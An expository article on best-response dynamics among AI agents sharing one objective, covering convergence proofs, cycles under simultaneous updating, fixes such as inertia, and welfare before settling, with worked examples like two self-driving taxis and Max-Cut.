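# Best-response dynamics among AI agents with a common objective: convergence, speed and welfare along the way

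## Agents with one shared objective, and what it means to best-respond

Best-response dynamics is a model from game theory of how several decision-makers adjust to one another over time. Each agent takes the others' current actions as fixed and switches to whichever of its own actions would give the best result. This changes the situation for the other agents, so they revise their choices too, and the process continues until no agent can do better by switching, or goes on forever. An agent can be anything that chooses between actions, such as a delivery robot, a program that learns from rewards, or a language model working on part of a larger job.

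The agents here all have the same objective. Economists have studied such groups since the 1950s under the name of team theory. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) lists where this assumption appears in AI. Many applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning give the whole team one reward. Planners write policies centrally for agents that then act on their own. In "assistance games", a robot's payoff is by definition the payoff of the human it helps. The assumption probably fits software better than people because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes, a designer can more easily give several AI systems exactly the same goal.

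### The game and its equilibria

The agents are numbered 1 to n. Agent i picks one action from a finite list, and an action profile lists one pick per agent. The shared objective W assigns every profile a a number W(a), its welfare. In a common-interest game, each agent's payoff is W(a). Other names for this are "common-payoff game", "identical-interest game" and "team game".

A best response of agent i is an action that maximizes W while all the other agents keep their current actions. If two actions tie, the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. A convenient rule is to keep its current action if that is already a best response.

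A Nash equilibrium is a profile at which every agent is playing a best response. In a common-interest game, this means that no change by a single agent raises W. If we treat two profiles as neighbors when they differ in one agent's action, the equilibria are the local peaks of W. The profile with the highest W is always a local peak, so every finite common-interest game has at least one equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues trace this observation to the economists Marschak and Radner in 1972. An equilibrium can still be far worse than the best profile, because moving from one to the other would require at least two agents to change together.

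Agents may also randomise, which can create further equilibria. An analysis of best-response dynamics can leave these out, because an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so some definite action is always among its best responses (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

### Taking turns and moving at once

In sequential dynamics, one agent at a time best-responds to the current profile while the others stay fixed. The next agent is chosen by fixed rotation or at random. In simultaneous dynamics, all agents best-respond at once to the previous step's profile.

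In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) consider simultaneous moves a more plausible model of a decentralised system than turn-taking, because taking turns requires some agreement on whose turn it is.

Simultaneous and turn-taking dynamics have the same resting points. If simultaneous dynamics produces the same profile twice in a row, every agent was already playing a best response, so the profile is an equilibrium. Confirming an equilibrium takes longer under turn-taking, because the profile must stay unchanged until every agent has had a turn.

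Until the agents stop revising, welfare W behaves differently depending on whether they revise one at a time or all at once. When a single agent revises, its gain is the team's gain, so W can only rise or stay level. When all agents revise at once, each calculates its gain as if the others will not change, but they do. The joint change can therefore lower W even if each agent's change would have raised it on its own.

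### Why a shared objective leaves a coordination problem

Agents that share one objective have nothing to bargain over, but they can still do badly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls it miscoordination when agents with a clear, common objective fail to align their behaviour to achieve it.

Emmons and colleagues have a small example with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. If the taxis take different groups the payoff is 2, and if both drive to the same place it is 1. There are two equally good equilibria, and nothing in the objective picks between them. Suppose both taxis are heading home and both revise at once. Each sees the work trip uncovered and switches to it. Now the home trip lacks a taxi, so both switch back, and the team earns 1 at every step though 2 was always one move away. Had either taxi waited, the problem would have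 vanished. (The game also has an equilibrium in which both taxis toss a fair coin, with an expected payoff of 1.5.)

The equilibria need not be equally good, either. In a game that Garrido-Merchán uses, each of two agents picks 0, 1 or 2. The team scores 10 if both pick 0, 6 if both pick 1 and 4 if both pick 2. It loses 20 if one agent picks 0 and the other picks 1, and any other mismatch scores 0. All three matches are equilibria. A planner who chose both actions would pick 0 for each agent. An agent that best-responds copies its partner's last action, because a match always scores higher than a mismatch. So if the agents take turns, both end up on the action the second mover started with. If that action was 2, the team stays at a score of 4.

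Moving at the same time can be far worse in this game. If one agent starts at 0 and the other at 1, each copies the other, so they keep swapping places and lose 20, the lowest payoff in the game, at every step.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Garrido-Merchán considers one possible start, in which an agent's partner is still picking at random, choosing each action with probability one third. The agent's expected payoffs are −3.33 for action 0, −4.67 for action 1 and 1.33 for action 2. It therefore picks 2, the cautious action, which has the highest expected payoff because it has the least to lose from a mismatch. The partner's best response to 2 is also 2, so the pair settles on the worst of the three equilibria, though neither agent has made a mistake.

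Garrido-Merchán concludes that, in general, treating a team as a single decision-maker preserves the best achievable value but doesn't specify which of several optimal profiles each agent should aim for. If agents each play their part of a different optimum, the joint outcome can be terrible.

### Potential games

Much of the theory concerns potential games, a wider class that includes common-interest games. A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ of the profile, called the potential, such that whenever a single agent changes its action, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. A common-interest game satisfies this with Φ = W. Conversely, replacing every agent's payoff in a potential game with Φ gives a common-interest game with the same best responses. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022)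 states this equivalence for equilibria. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) explains that the replacement discards a "nonstrategic" part of each agent's payoff, which depends only on what the others do and so doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Results on whether the dynamics settles, and how fast, therefore carry over between the two classes, but results on welfare do not, because the discarded part counts towards how well off the agents are. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a potential game with Φ equal to 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do, since any change in Φ equals the change in payoff for the agent who switches. Best-responding agents end up at mutual defection, which maximises Φ but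 gives the lowest total payoff in the game. In a common-interest game, the maximum of Φ is also the maximum of W, so agents who reach it have the highest possible welfare, although they may still stop at a lower local maximum.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues define a potential game as one in which each agent's payoff equals the potential plus a fixed constant for that agent. Taken literally, this is narrower than the usual definition and excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Their convergence results don't depend on this difference, because an agent choosing a best response compares only its own options.

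### A worked example: two agents and three resources

Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games*, study teams that divide resources among themselves, such as defenders choosing which targets to protect. Their smallest example is a covering game, in which a resource counts once however many agents take it. Call the resources A, B and C, worth 1, 1.1 and 0.1. Agent 1 may take A or B, and agent 2 may take B or C. Either may also take nothing, which is how both begin. (In the original the values are 1, 1 + ε and ε for a small ε; here ε is 0.1.)

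Welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent has taken:

| | Agent 2 takes nothing | Agent 2 takes B | Agent 2 takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes nothing | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 1 takes A | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Agent 1 moves up and down a column and agent 2 moves along a row, so an equilibrium is a cell whose value is the largest in both its column and its row. The two equilibria are (A, B), where agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, and (B, C). Welfare is 2.1 at (A, B), the highest possible, and 1.2 at (B, C). Both agents must change their choices to get from (B, C) to (A, B). If only agent 1 switches to A, or only agent 2 switches to B, welfare drops to 1.1.

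Konda and colleagues trace the run in which agent 1 goes first. With nothing taken, agent 1 chooses B over A because B is worth 1.1 and A is worth 1. Agent 2 would add nothing by also taking B, so it takes C, which adds 0.1. Neither agent can then raise the total by switching, so the run ends at 1.2. The first move may be a mistake, because agent 1 gains an advantage of 0.1 by taking a resource that agent 2 could have covered, and this leaves A uncovered for good.

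The remaining runs are new calculations from the same payoffs. If agent 2 goes first, it takes B, because 1.1 is greater than 0.1. Agent 1 then takes A because B is already covered, and the team stops at 2.1. With the same objective, starting point and revision rule, changing the order of turns raises the result from 1.2 to 2.1.

If both agents revise at once, they cycle. Both respond to an empty board by taking B, so welfare is 1.1. With the other on B, agent 1 then moves to A and agent 2 moves to C, and welfare is again 1.1. Agent 1 now prefers B to A, because with agent 2 on C, welfare would be 1.2 instead of 1.1. Agent 2 prefers B to C, because with agent 1 on A, welfare would be 2.1 instead of 1.1. Both return to B, and the same moves repeat.

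| Step | Agent 1 first | Agent 2 first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B, nothing): 1.1 | (nothing, B): 1.1 | (B, B): 1.1 |
| 2 | (B, C): 1.2 | (A, B): 2.1 | (A, C): 1.1 |
| 3 | (B, C): 1.2 | (A, B): 2.1 | (B, B): 1.1 |
| 4 | (B, C): 1.2 | (A, B): 2.1 | (A, C): 1.1 |
| Average, steps 1–4 | 1.175 | 1.85 | 1.1 |

The simultaneous run always does worse than either equilibrium. Pairing agent 1's action from one half of the cycle with agent 2's action from the other half gives one of the two equilibria, (B, C) or (A, B). Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that such pairings give equilibria for every two-cycle of this kind between two agents in a potential game. They also prove that if best responses are unique, two agents moving at once can end only in an equilibrium or a two-cycle.

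If either agent misses a single turn while the other moves, however, the cycle ends and the team lands in an equilibrium immediately. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on who moved and when. Of the nine possible starting cells in the welfare table, five lead to the cycle (including the two that make it up), two lead to the equilibrium worth 2.1, and two lead to the one worth 1.2.

### Settling, speed and welfare on the way

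The example separates three questions that are easily confused: whether the process settles, how many steps it takes to settle, and how well the team does in the meantime.

In a sequential step, one agent revises its action, while in a simultaneous step all n agents do. Konda and colleagues count in rounds, where each agent gets one turn per round, which makes the comparison fairer. In the covering game, both sequential runs are finished after one round.

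The welfare of the profiles that a team visits before it settles is its transient welfare. One can measure it at a single step, as W(a(t)), where a(t) is the profile after step t. Or one can average it over the steps so far:

(W(a(1)) + W(a(2)) + … + W(a(T))) / T

The single-step measure suits a team that deliberates for a limited time and then acts once on the profile it has reached, while the average suits a team that earns or loses at every step. The two measures can rank methods differently. In simulations with three agents, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues compared simultaneous best responses with softmax policy gradient, a standard learning rule that gradually shifts probability towards better actions. The gradient rule ended at equilibria with slightly higher payoffs, but simultaneous best response earned more on average along the way.

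The usual measure for final outcomes is the price of anarchy, which for an objective that is never negative is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible welfare. Here it is 1.2 / 2.1, or about 0.57. As ε shrinks, it approaches one half, which is also the lowest value that Konda and colleagues find for any covering problem with a shared objective. Some papers invert the ratio, including Garrido-Merchán's, so under that definition the same game has a price of anarchy of 1.75 and a lower number is better.

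The price of anarchy bounds welfare only at equilibria. The simultaneous run never reaches an equilibrium, so it can stay at 1.1 / 2.1, about 0.52, which is below that bound. Even a process that is guaranteed to settle may take too long for its endpoint to matter. Konda and colleagues study transient welfare because reaching an equilibrium can take exponentially many steps, and a real team may have very many agents, little computing time, or a task that changes before the process ends.

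### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof that holds for every game gives a guarantee without assuming anything about which games occur in practice. Similarly, one counterexample, the covering game, is enough to refute any claim that simultaneous revision always settles. Such arguments don't show how common the bad games are, and a bound that one contrived example attains may be far too pessimistic for nearly all other games.

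Theorems about random games address that gap by describing what happens, with high probability or on average, when the payoff table is filled with independent random numbers. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) considers two agents with n actions each. If the agents share their payoffs, the expected number of equilibria is n²/(2n − 1), or about 25 when n is 50. If their payoffs are unrelated, the expected number is one. So a typical common-interest game has many equilibria where the dynamics can stop, most of them presumably not the best. But "typical" here means typical of random tables, in which the value of one profile carries no information about the value of its neighbours, and real objectives are rarely like that. In the covering game, for example, changing one agent's action alters the total by at most the value of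 the resources involved, and an agent's contribution shrinks when others cover the same resources.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have a proof for two agents with many actions. For three and four agents they have simulations, and they conjecture that the result extends to larger teams. Simulations can provide very convincing evidence of a pattern for the sizes and payoff distributions tested, but they may miss rare failures, and they don't explain why the pattern occurs.

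All of this assumes that agents can compute a best response exactly, but reinforcement learners have to estimate it from sampled rewards. If they take turns, much of the theory still holds. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) proves, for one class of cooperative problems, that alternating approximate best responses keep raising a common potential and end near an equilibrium, with a gap that depends on the learning errors. If they all learn at once, each learner's rewards shift as its partners change, and the convergence guarantee of Q-learning, the standard single-agent method, no longer applies, as Garrido-Merchán stresses. Experiments are then needed to find out how closely real learners follow the model.

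Language models are even further from best response, because nothing forces a model that reads a description of the game to best-respond. Experiments can still measure its behaviour. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers around 53,000 plays of small games, reports that two copies of one model converge readily when they need to match but, much like the taxis, tend to duplicate each other's choice when they need to differ. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on tasks that include choosing the same one of many equally valid actions without communicating. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) finds that groups of language models overreact and keep switching when their information about the group is imperfect.

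Such findings hold for particular models and prompts, and the same behavior can have different causes. A team that keeps switching may be best-responding but caught in a two-cycle, in which case having one agent wait a turn would end the cycle. Or its agents may not be best-responding at all. To tell which, an experimenter has to compare each choice with the best response to the previous round, because the team's score can be the same in both cases.

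## Proofs of convergence: taking turns always settles, moving at once may not

Agents that take turns reach an equilibrium in every finite common-interest game. To see why, suppose each agent keeps its current action whenever that action is a best response. An agent then changes its action only when doing so strictly raises the shared payoff W, so the team can never return to a profile it has left. There are finitely many profiles, so the changes must stop. If every agent keeps getting turns, the changes can stop only at a profile where no agent can raise W by changing only its own action, which is an equilibrium.

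The argument holds for any improving move, not just a best response, and the agents can take their turns in any order. Game theorists call this the finite improvement property, and Milchtaich credits the result for potential games to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley.

The proof needs some other premises. With infinitely many actions, W could keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts without ever reaching a peak. If agents misjudge their payoffs, or act on an out-of-date view of the others, a change that looks like an improvement may lower W, and the team can return to earlier profiles. Without a sensible rule for ties, agents whose choices make no difference to W could keep switching for ever. The proof also requires that only one agent move at a time.

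Simultaneous revision breaks only the last of these premises, as the two taxis do when both switch to the uncovered trip.

### Two agents moving at once

When two agents with unique best responses move simultaneously, play either settles or enters a two-cycle. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove this lemma by treating a simultaneous run as two interleaved turn-taking runs.

Call the agents' starting actions a₀ and b₀. At step t, agent 1 plays aₜ, its best response to bₜ₋₁, and agent 2 plays bₜ, its best response to aₜ₋₁. Now follow only the consequences of a₀. Agent 2 answers it with b₁, agent 1 answers b₁ with a₂, agent 2 answers a₂ with b₃, and so on. None of this depends on b₀, which starts a separate chain of its own:

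- Path from agent 1's starting action: a₀, b₁, a₂, b₃, …
- Path from agent 2's starting action: b₀, a₁, b₂, a₃, …

Neighbouring entries on the path from a₀ form the profiles (a₀, b₁), (a₂, b₁), (a₂, b₃) and so on. From each profile to the next, one agent best-responds while the other keeps its action. This is a turn-taking run, so W rises until the run stops at an equilibrium (a\*, b\*). The path from b₀ likewise stops at an equilibrium (a′, b′).

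The team's actual profile at each step takes one action from each path. Once both paths have stopped, the team is therefore at (a\*, b′) on even steps and at (a′, b\*) on odd steps. If the two equilibria are the same, the team has settled. If they differ, it alternates for ever between these two profiles. Neither profile can be a resting point, because two different equilibria can't share an action when best responses are unique. If a\* and a′ were the same action, b\* and b′ would both have to be the one best response to it, so the equilibria would be the same.

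In the covering game, agent 1's starting action leads to (A, B) and agent 2's leads to (B, C), so the team alternates between (B, B) and (A, C).

Two agents moving at once therefore settle from every starting point if and only if the game has exactly one equilibrium. If there are two or more, the agents can cycle when each starts with its action from a different equilibrium. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also prove that in large random common-interest games, two agents moving at once almost always end up in a cycle.

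The proof gives no guarantee about welfare along the way. W rises along each path, but the profiles on a path pair one agent's current action with the other's next action, and the team generally doesn't play these profiles.

If an agent breaks ties by keeping its current action whenever that is a best response, its move depends on its own last action as well as its partner's, so the run no longer splits into two separate paths. Giving each agent a fixed ranking of its actions and breaking ties in favor of the highest-ranked avoids this problem. While W stays level along a path, each agent can then only move up its ranking, so it must eventually stop changing its action.

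### Three or more agents

The splitting argument fails with a third agent, because each agent responds to two others. Agent 1's action at step t depends on what agents 2 and 3 did at step t − 1, and each of those actions depended on two actions at step t − 2. The effects of the starting actions therefore mix, and the process no longer splits into independent turn-taking runs along which W must rise.

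Longer cycles do occur. Bosshard (2016), in *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games*, describes a game from a 2014 paper by Coucheney, Durand, Gaujal and Touati. Each of n agents picks a number from 0 to k − 1, where k is a prime larger than n. W is minus the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by k, so the best possible welfare is 0. If the remainder is h, and h is not zero, every agent's unique best response is to lower its own number by h, wrapping around past zero. If one agent does this, W reaches 0 immediately. If m agents do it at once, they subtract mh in total, and the new remainder is that of (1 − m)h divided by k, which is never zero when m is between 2 and n.

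With three agents and five actions each, a run looks like this:

| Step | Actions | Remainder | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | (0, 4, 4) | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The cycle has length four. Of the 125 profiles, 25 are equilibria, and the team cycles in this way from each of the other 100. With 7 actions per agent the cycle has length 6, and with 13 it has length 12.

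The structure of the objective matters more than the number of agents, though. Suppose W is a sum of terms that each depend on only two agents' actions. For any two profiles x and y, let L(x, y) be the total obtained by scoring every agent's action in x against its partners' actions in y. Each pair of agents enters twice, once each way round, so L(x, y) = L(y, x). When everyone best-responds to the current profile xₜ, the next profile xₜ₊₁ is the one that maximises L(x, xₜ) over x. Therefore

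L(xₜ₊₁, xₜ) ≥ L(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = L(xₜ, xₜ₋₁),

and with unique best responses the inequality is strict unless xₜ₊₁ = xₜ₋₁. L can't rise for ever, so the team ends in an equilibrium or a two-cycle, however many agents it has. The two-agent lemma is a special case. The remainder game escapes the argument because the effect of one agent's number depends on all the others together.

Computer scientists know a version of this result from networks in which each node copies the majority of its neighbours. Copying the majority is a best response if the team's score is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) credits Goles and Olivos with the theorem that symmetric threshold networks, which include these majority networks, always reach a fixed point or a cycle of period two.

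A compromise between moving together and taking turns can do worse than either. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) describes majority networks in which fixed blocks of nodes take turns and the nodes within a block move together. These networks can have cycles of any length. The same kind of network always settles when nodes move one at a time, and never has a cycle longer than two when they all move at once.

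### Letting agents skip turns

The simplest way to make simultaneous updating converge is to add inertia, so that at each step each agent revises with some probability p and otherwise keeps its current action. From any profile, there is then some chance that agents move one at a time for the next several steps and reach an equilibrium. This chance may be tiny, but it has a positive minimum over the finitely many profiles, so such a run eventually happens with probability one. Once the team reaches an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its action.

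This argument uses weak acyclicity, which means that from every profile, some sequence of one-agent best responses leads to an equilibrium. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) notes that without this property, best-response dynamics can't reach an equilibrium from some starting profiles. The monotone-welfare proof shows that every common-interest game is weakly acyclic.

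Best response can settle reliably even if some agents never move alone. Coucheney and colleagues studied rules that draw each group of movers at random, with fixed probabilities. They call a rule separable if some of the possible groups can be listed so that each adds exactly one new agent, until everyone is included. For example, a rule that sometimes picks agent 1, sometimes agents 1 and 2, and sometimes all three agents is separable, although agents 2 and 3 never move alone. As Bosshard presents their theorem, best response settles with probability one in every potential game with unique best responses if and only if the rule is separable.

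To see why separability is enough, suppose the team kept returning to profiles that aren't equilibria, and take the one with the highest W. With positive probability, the next groups to move are those on the list, in order. Agents who are already best-responding stay put. In the first group where someone wants to move, everyone but the newcomer has already had a chance to move and declined, so only the newcomer moves, and W rises. The team has now reached either an equilibrium, which it never leaves, or a non-equilibrium with higher W to which it also keeps returning. The first contradicts the assumption that the team keeps returning to the original profile, and the second contradicts the choice of that profile as the one with the highest W. The remainder game shows that some agent must sometimes move alone, since in that game two or more simultaneous movers never reach an equilibrium.

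Eventual convergence may still take far too long. If each agent moves independently with probability p at each step, two agents in a two-cycle escape at the first step on which exactly one of them moves. This takes 1/(2p(1 − p)) steps on average, which is 2 steps when p is 1/2 and about 50 when p is 0.99. The remainder game with 20 agents and 23 actions each also requires exactly one agent to move, which takes fewer than 3 steps on average when p is 1/20 but about 52,000 when p is 1/2.

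*Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) proves bounds on this waiting time for agents that interact only with their neighbours in a network. In the basic case, agents choose black or white and want to match their neighbours. The potential is the number of neighbouring pairs that disagree, which the agents' moves tend to reduce. Let Δ be the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and m₀ the initial number of disagreeing pairs. If p is below (1 − ε)/Δ for some ε between 0 and 1, the expected time to settle is of order m₀/(pε). Setting p = 1/(2Δ) gives a time of order Δm₀.

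The proof adapts the potential argument by showing that the potential improves on average. An agent that wants to switch would remove at least one disagreement by switching alone, but disagreeing neighbours who switch together still disagree, which reduces the gain. When p is below 1/Δ, an agent has on average less than one neighbour switching at the same time, so the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Penna and Viennot extend the method to other potential games made up of two-agent games on a network, replacing Δ with a measure that also accounts for the size of the payoffs.

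If agents first announce that they want to switch, each can set its probability of switching according to how many of its disagreeing neighbours also want to switch. This reduces the expected convergence time to order m₀. On one family of networks with n agents, this method takes about n steps, compared with about n^1.5 when the probability is based on the maximum number of neighbours.

Keeping p fixed as the network grows can make convergence extremely slow. Penna and Viennot take two groups of n agents, with every agent linked to everyone in the other group. Let p be one half, and suppose that two thirds of the left group are white and two thirds of the right group are black. The white agents on the left want to match the black majority on the right, and about half of them switch, which leaves the left group about two thirds black. Meanwhile, the right group becomes about two thirds white.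 The two groups have swapped colours, and the same thing happens at the next step. Only an unusually lopsided set of random draws can end this cycle, and the expected wait grows exponentially with n. The wait is still very long if p shrinks with n, but more slowly than n to the power −1/3. Penna and Viennot leave open what happens when p shrinks at a rate between that and 1/n.

Agents may overlap because computing a best response takes time. *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games* (Durand, Garin and Gaujal, 2018) models this by giving each agent a random clock and a time δ to compute its response. If another agent changes its action in the meantime, the response may be out of date and lower the potential. Long runs without overlaps still happen eventually, so the agents settle with probability one. For randomly drawn potential games, the paper proves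 that a well-chosen clock rate gives an average time of order δn log n / log log n. The best rate in its simulations was surprisingly high, with an overlap probability of about 0.78. The pessimistic result in Penna and Viennot's example therefore depends on its network and starting point, and agents in a less contrived game may be able to revise much more often.

### Random errors and blindness to one's own effect

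Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest another fix, a small random perturbation of each best response, which they expect to break two-cycles and restore convergence. Based on the two-path picture, this seems less reliable than a skipped turn, which always ends a two-cycle between two agents. A perturbation replaces one agent's action, so one path restarts from the new action, and the cycle ends only if that path now leads to the equilibrium the other path has already reached. If perturbations continue, they can also push the team out of an equilibrium and back into a cycle.

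With persistent noise, a team can settle only in a statistical sense. Bosshard describes a smoothed best response, in which agents choose each action with a probability that increases exponentially with its payoff. If the rule for choosing movers is separable, the long-run share of time spent away from equilibria goes to zero as the noise does. This theorem doesn't cover a rule under which everyone always moves, because that rule is not separable.

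Bläsius, Feilhauer and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Traffic Assignment*, keep simultaneous moves but change what the agents respond to. They study travellers who share vehicles, so a road gets cheaper as more people use it. In their example, two travellers on different roads pay 1 each. Either could save nearly all of this by joining the other, so both switch at once, end up on different roads again, and pay slightly more than 1 each. Then both switch back. The cycling stops if each traveller compares routes at current prices and ignores how its own switch would change them. Bläsius and colleagues prove that this "impact-blind" rule always settles in their setting, and in an experiment with realistic travel demand for Stuttgart it settled in fewer than 20 rounds.

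But the two travellers in the example then stay on separate roads, each paying 1, because neither accounts for the saving from joining the other. They settle at a profile that isn't a Nash equilibrium. The difference is probably minor with thousands of travellers, each with very little effect on prices, but it could matter a great deal for a team of two or three agents.

### Smaller steps and longer memories

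Simultaneous moves do harm because each agent makes a complete switch. Suppose instead that agents randomise, and each gradually shifts its probabilities towards its current best response. In continuous time, the rule is

dx/dt = BR(x) − x,

where x lists all the agents' probabilities and BR(x) lists their best responses. Over a very short interval, each agent shifts only a small amount of probability. The effect of two agents shifting together is proportional to the product of two small amounts, which is negligible next to their separate effects. Expected welfare therefore rises at a rate equal to the sum of the individual gains, even though everyone is moving at once.

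*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) proves that in almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, this process converges at an exponential rate to an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. A companion paper shows that the result also holds for almost every common-interest game. This needed a separate proof because common-interest games have zero volume within the class of potential games, so the first result would be true even if all of them were exceptions.

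The proof is difficult for equilibria where agents randomise. A run can reach one in finite time, rest there for any length of time, and then leave, so its starting point doesn't determine its later path or how fast it converges. Swenson and colleagues show that welfare changes fast enough near such an equilibrium that any run converging to it must arrive in finite time. In finite time, the dynamics can't shrink a set of starting points with positive volume to a set with zero volume. So the set of starting points that lead to these equilibria must have zero volume.

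For the two taxis, equal starting probabilities are an exception. If both start with an 80% probability of driving home, they shift towards the work trip at the same rate until they reach 50%, where neither has a reason to prefer either trip. If one starts at 80% and the other at 79%, the second drops below 50% first. The first then turns back towards home, and they end up serving different groups. Equal starts have zero volume among all possible starts, but two copies of the same program could easily begin with one, so a guarantee for "almost every" start may offer little reassurance for identical agents.

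Fictitious play is an older method in which each agent best-responds to the average of the others' past actions instead of just their last ones. If xₜ is the average of the first t rounds of play, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (BR(xₜ) − xₜ)/(t + 1).

This is the continuous process run in discrete steps that shrink over time. Replacing the factor 1/(t + 1) with 1 gives simultaneous best response.

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that the averages approach the set of equilibria in every finite common-interest game. They gave no rate of convergence, and the results on speed are much less encouraging. The theorem also concerns agents' beliefs about one another, not their actions. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* argues that convergence of beliefs is therefore the wrong standard for coordination problems, and cites a 1993 example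 by Fudenberg and Kreps.

In the taxi example, both taxis first drive home. Each then expects the other to drive home again, so both drive to work next. Each has now seen the other make both trips equally often and is indifferent between them. If both break the tie by driving home, the pattern repeats. Their beliefs converge to 50% for each trip, which is an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 1.5, but they always make the same trip as each other and earn 1. If they break ties with independent coin tosses, they soon pick different trips, and from then on each has a reason to stick with its choice.

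### Schedules that nobody controls

Random schedules settle because every useful sequence of movers eventually comes up. Guaranteeing that agents settle under every schedule is a much stronger requirement. In *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2015) let an adversary choose which agents move at each step, provided the schedule is fair, meaning that every agent moves infinitely often. They consider agents that respond only to the others' recent actions, as best-responding agents do when best responses are unique. If such a system has two or more resting points, some starting point and some fair schedule keep it from ever settling. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (2009), an earlier version of this work, applies the result to best response in games with two or more equilibria.

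A history is committed if every fair schedule from that point leads to the same resting point. If the system always settled, every run would eventually become committed. Jaggard and colleagues show that an uncommitted history must exist, and that from any such history the adversary can eventually let any given agent move without the run becoming committed. By doing this for each agent in turn, over and over, the adversary produces a fair run that never becomes committed.

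This is compatible with convergence under random schedules, because the schedules that prevent settling have probability zero under a separable rule. Which result matters more for a real team depends on whether something other than chance, such as a shared clock or a regular delay, coordinates the moves.

Convergence is even harder to guarantee when messages are delayed, because agents may respond to actions that others have already abandoned. *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, by Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues, studies this case. One example it gives is internet routing, where route announcements take time to reach routers and oscillations can cause outages. The paper proves that if best responses are unique and there are either two agents or two actions per agent, convergence is guaranteed exactly when the game is dominance-solvable. A game is dominance-solvable if each agent has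 only one action left after repeatedly deleting any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Games with two equilibria, such as the taxis' game, are not dominance-solvable, so they have no such guarantee.

Engelberg and colleagues prove that, for games in general, no algorithm can always determine whether agents with delayed messages are guaranteed to settle, even when the number of agents is fixed at eleven. They leave open whether the problem is tractable for potential games.

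## Worst-case proofs on the number of steps

Agents who take turns always reach an equilibrium, but the proof gives only a weak upper bound on the number of switches. A team of n agents with m actions each has mⁿ profiles and never returns to one it has left, so it makes at most mⁿ − 1 switches. For 10 agents with 10 actions each, this bound is nearly 10 billion.

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, count how often the agents have to evaluate W. If the agents take turns in a fixed rotation, the worst-case bound is also of order mⁿ. A planner who checked every profile would need mⁿ evaluations and would find the best one. So the bound doesn't rule out that the agents evaluate W as often as this planner and still stop at a poor equilibrium.

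Long runs aren't surprising if W is an arbitrary table, since the table itself has mⁿ entries. Most real objectives have a much shorter description, for example a sum of terms that each involve a few agents. Even for some of these simple objectives, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of agents n, doubling each time the team grows by a fixed number of agents, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

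### Max-Cut as a team game

The standard examples come from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a common-interest game with one agent per node. Each agent picks left or right, and W is the total weight of the links whose ends are on different sides. An equilibrium is a division that no single node can improve by switching sides. The two-taxi game is Max-Cut on a single link, with a constant payoff of 1 added.

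Take four agents in a line, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 on the links from agent 1 to agent 4. All four start on the left (L), and they get turns in an unhelpful order:

| Step | Who switches | Sides of agents 1 to 4 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | L L L L | 0 |
| 1 | Agent 1 | R L L L | 1 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | R R L L | 2 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | L R L L | 3 |
| 4 | Agent 3 | L R R L | 4 |
| 5 | Agent 2 | L L R L | 5 |
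| 6 | Agent 1 | R L R L | 6 |

Every switch is a best response. Agent 1 moves three times because agent 2 keeps changing sides, and agent 2 moves twice because agent 3 changes sides. If agent 2 had moved first and agent 4 second, the team would have reached a welfare of 6 in two switches. With n agents and weights from 1 to n − 1, the slower order takes n(n − 1)/2 switches, or 4,950 for 100 agents.

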